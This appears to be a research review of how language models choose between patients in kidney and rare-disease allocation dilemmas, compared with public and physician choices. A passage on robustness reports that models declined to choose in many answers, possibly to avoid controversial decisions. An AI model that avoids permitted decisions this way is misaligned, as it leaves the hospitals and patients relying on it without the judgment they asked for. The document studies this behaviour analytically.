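The models learned to flip coins, but usually not on the same questions as people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors are unavoidable without information about who is answering. If people flipped on a random 30% of questions, 70% of any model's flips would land on questions where the person had chosen a patient.

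### When blame is the only difference

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, published in August 2026 by three of the same researchers, found the opposite behaviour. It tested 12 models released between December 2024 and April 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of them ran both with and without extended reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering), giving 19 configurations in total.

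The cases came from a 2024 study in which Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues asked people whether responsibility should affect who gets a kidney. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. The patient who doesn't get the kidney stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year.

In one set of cases, the models and people rated B's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for the habit itself were almost identical, at 4.43 for models and 4.42 for people. The models rated B slightly less responsible for the kidney failure (3.76 against 3.94) and for missing the transplant (3.37 against 3.56), though the configurations with extended reasoning matched people on both.

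The other set was about who should get the kidney. Here B had given up the habit, and B's doctor expected B not to relapse, and to recover as well and live as long as A. This removes the medical reasons for preferring A and leaves blame as the main reason. Still, 67.6% of people chose A, 3.2% chose B and the rest wanted a random decision. The models chose a random decision in 82.6% of trials.

These cases also differed in whether B could have known about the risk. The models' ratings, now on a scale from 1 to 7, depended heavily on this, but people's ratings hardly changed, so the table gives one average for people.

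| | Models, B knew the risk | Models, B had no easy way to know | People, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the habit | 6.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.1 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| B is at fault for missing the kidney | 3.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Deciding by the habit would be unfair | 5.3 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 24% | 8% | 68% |

The first column is the best evidence for the gap named in the paper's title. When B knew the risk, the models held B about as responsible for the habit and the illness as people did, but they gave A the kidney about a third as often as people did. The models treated a patient who had received false reassurance much like one who couldn't have known the risk, whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI agent.

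### How robust is the preference for chance?

The share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. So the format of the main experiment seems to have strengthened the tendency, but didn't create it.

Wording mattered less. In a test with five of the models, they chose the third option in 79% of answers when it was "decide randomly", 74% when it was "flip a coin" and 59% when it was "decline to choose". The researchers took the lower figure for declining as a sign that the models favour equal chances. That is reasonable, but since the models still declined in 59% of answers, some of the random decisions may come from a tendency to avoid controversial choices.

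Two models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time and never chose at random, so it was harsher than the public on B, the patient with the habit. GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to B in about 20% of trials.

Extended reasoning widened the gap slightly. It raised the ratings of B's responsibility for missing the kidney by 0.56 points out of 5, and the share of random decisions from 81.5% to 88.0%. Most of the increase in random decisions came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from choosing A in 33% of trials to 2%, and GPT-5.4 mini, which went from 59% to 46%. The other five models already chose A in 5% of trials or fewer, so they had little room to change.

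The researchers also examined written reasoning from five of the models. In 279 trials, a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, the model acknowledged B's responsibility in its reasoning and gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. The researchers sorted most of the responses by keyword search, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. Still, the text makes it unlikely that the models had overlooked B's habit.

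### Why the earlier models picked a patient

The two kidney studies seem to contradict each other, since models rarely chose at random in the earlier one and usually did in the later one. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* attributes the difference to the patients, who in the earlier study differed in age, dependents and other attributes people commonly treat as relevant, but in the later one differed only in blame.

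This explains just part of the contrast, because some of the earlier pairs also differed only in drinking. In those pairs, the models usually gave the kidney to the lighter drinker and seldom used the coin. Another difference is that only the later questions said both patients would do equally well. In the earlier ones, a model could count heavy drinking as a sign of a worse outcome.

The two studies also used different models, except for Llama 3.3, and newer training may have made models less likely to penalise a habit. Running the old pairs on the new models would help separate these explanations.

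### Equal shares in rare disease care

Blame is a narrow test, because most allocation decisions depend on need, cost and benefit. For *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 208 cases about rare diseases and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case ended with two medically defensible options that served different values, such as giving a patient an expensive treatment or keeping the money for others. The models had to answer with a single letter and didn't see the researchers' labels for the options.

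The labels were justice, autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm). When the justice option was available, every model chose it more often than any other, in 57% to 70% of cases. Zhao and colleagues divided justice further into priority for the neediest, help for the disadvantaged, equal shares and the greatest total benefit. Among these, the models chose equal shares most often.

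They conclude that the models give too little weight to how ill a patient is. The labels don't quite support this. They define equal shares in terms of whether a therapy costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate part of the budget. A model that rejected such a therapy might be following that rule, but NICE could reject it because it buys too few QALYs for the money, so the answer alone doesn't show which rule the model was closer to.

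In the three GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. A model that chose autonomy half the time when a committee decided would choose it about 85% of the time when an individual did. About 91% of the GPT models' answers to justice cases came from cases with a committee, so some of what looks like a general preference for justice could be a response to the word "committee".

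GPT-4.1 also drafted all the cases. Other software, playing a doctor and an ethicist, criticised the drafts before six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked the cases for realism. The study has no human answers to the same cases, so it can't show whether doctors would have favoured justice less.

### Twenty-five doctors and 12 models

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States and to 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The dilemmas cover medical advice in general, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against her will, and only some involve scarce resources. OpenAI paid for part of the research.

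The method is another discrete choice model. For each case, the researchers scored each option on the same four values, with +1 for promoting a value, −1 for violating it and 0 for not affecting it. Suppose one option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, and the other promotes autonomy and has no effect on beneficence. The first option's score minus the second's is +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. With a weight of 1 on beneficence and 0.8 on autonomy, the first option's advantage is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the logit formula gives it a 35% chance of being chosen. The researchers fitted the four weights to each respondent's choices and converted them into shares that add up to 100%.

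Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, while the doctors as a group gave it 44%. Overall, the models' priorities were about as varied as the doctors'.

These shares depend on judgements about what each option promotes. When other physicians relabelled the cases, two of them gave the same label only 59% of the time. The new labels changed the top value for six of the 12 models. The ranking of models by distance from the doctors was more stable, so the finding that some models are unusual is more reliable than any one model's percentages.

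Each model's answers were again far more uniform than those of a group of people. In the median case, 18 of the 25 doctors chose one option and seven the other. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in the median case, and the models' answers varied no more on cases that divided the doctors. Each doctor answered only once, though, so the study can't show how consistent a single doctor would be.

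A doctor with unusual priorities affects only her own patients, and they can ask for a second opinion. If a hospital chain uses one model everywhere, any unusual priorities it has affect every patient, and asking again will usually produce the same advice. Chandak and colleagues note that the models cover most of the values on both sides in their written explanations before choosing one option. This helps a reader who wants to disagree, but it doesn't change which option the model recommends.

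### Telling a model which rule to use

A hospital could give the model a rule, such as "choose the patient who gains the most QALYs", instead of relying on its default. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can adopt different priorities on demand, and cite evidence that this ability is limited. Zhao and colleagues found that the answer can also change because of details nobody meant as instructions, such as who makes the decision.

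A test of the QALY rule would need cases where the rule and the default disagree. Suppose patient A would gain 10 years at a quality of 0.8 (8 QALYs) and patient B would gain 12 years at 0.6 (7.2 QALYs). A model that follows the rule should choose A, even if B has three children or A used to smoke.

If the hospital already has the years and quality scores, a spreadsheet can apply the rule without this uncertainty. A language model would be more useful for estimating those numbers from a patient's notes. But its values could still affect the estimates, for example if it gave a former smoker a worse prognosis than the evidence supports.

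### Is disagreement with the public an error?

The argument that the public should set the values because it pays for the health service applies to language models too. Survey respondents are also identifiable, at least as a group, so a patient who loses out can find out whose views counted against her. Nobody can tell her whose views a model's default reflects. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* also points to a practical danger. A doctor who sees a model rate a smoker as responsible for his illness may expect its recommendation to follow from that judgment and not notice that the recommendation is based on a different principle.

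But refusing to penalise patients for past behaviour is a respectable position. The researchers say there is no consensus that behaviour should affect allocation, and Bunnik rejects blame as a criterion for liver transplants. The case is stronger when B has given up the habit and would do as well as A, because choosing A would then save no more life. A hospital that holds this view would want a model whose choices differ from those of two-thirds of the public.

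The public's answers are also less one-sided than the majority suggests. Asked whether deciding by the habit would be unfair, people gave an average rating of 3.9, almost exactly neutral. If a hospital followed one person's answer, chosen at random, B would get the kidney about 18% of the time. With the models' answers, B would get it just over 40% of the time, and with Llama 4 Scout's, close to 0%. Someone who wants a system to reflect the whole public therefore has reason to object to Llama 4 Scout too, even though it agrees with the majority.

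The models' responses to what B could have known seem easier to defend than the human ones. Most accounts of responsibility excuse people who couldn't have known about a risk. Human respondents barely distinguished between the versions, perhaps because they hadn't read them closely or because they were reacting to the habit itself. An allocation AI that copied this pattern would penalise patients from communities with poor access to health information.

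Fine-tuning on public choices would probably remove some of this leniency. In Dickerson and colleagues' experiment, training made the models favour lighter drinkers more often. That is an improvement if the goal is to predict people's choices, but the same training would make the model worse for a hospital that has decided to ignore past drinking.

Other departures from public opinion are harder to defend. Ignoring dependents follows a recognisable principle, that a childless patient's life counts equally with a parent's. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to choose the patient with *fewer* dependents doesn't follow from that principle, and it partly disappeared when the questions were asked separately. If an answer changes with the label on a patient or with the previous question, a hospital can treat it as an error rather than a rival moral view, without first deciding whether the public is right.

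A hospital that relies on a model's default hasn't adopted a policy, even if the default is defensible. Chandak and colleagues caution that their results describe particular versions of each model. After a routine update, a model that usually favours the patient without a harmful habit could start choosing by coin toss, and the hospital would have changed how it treats smokers without anyone deciding to.
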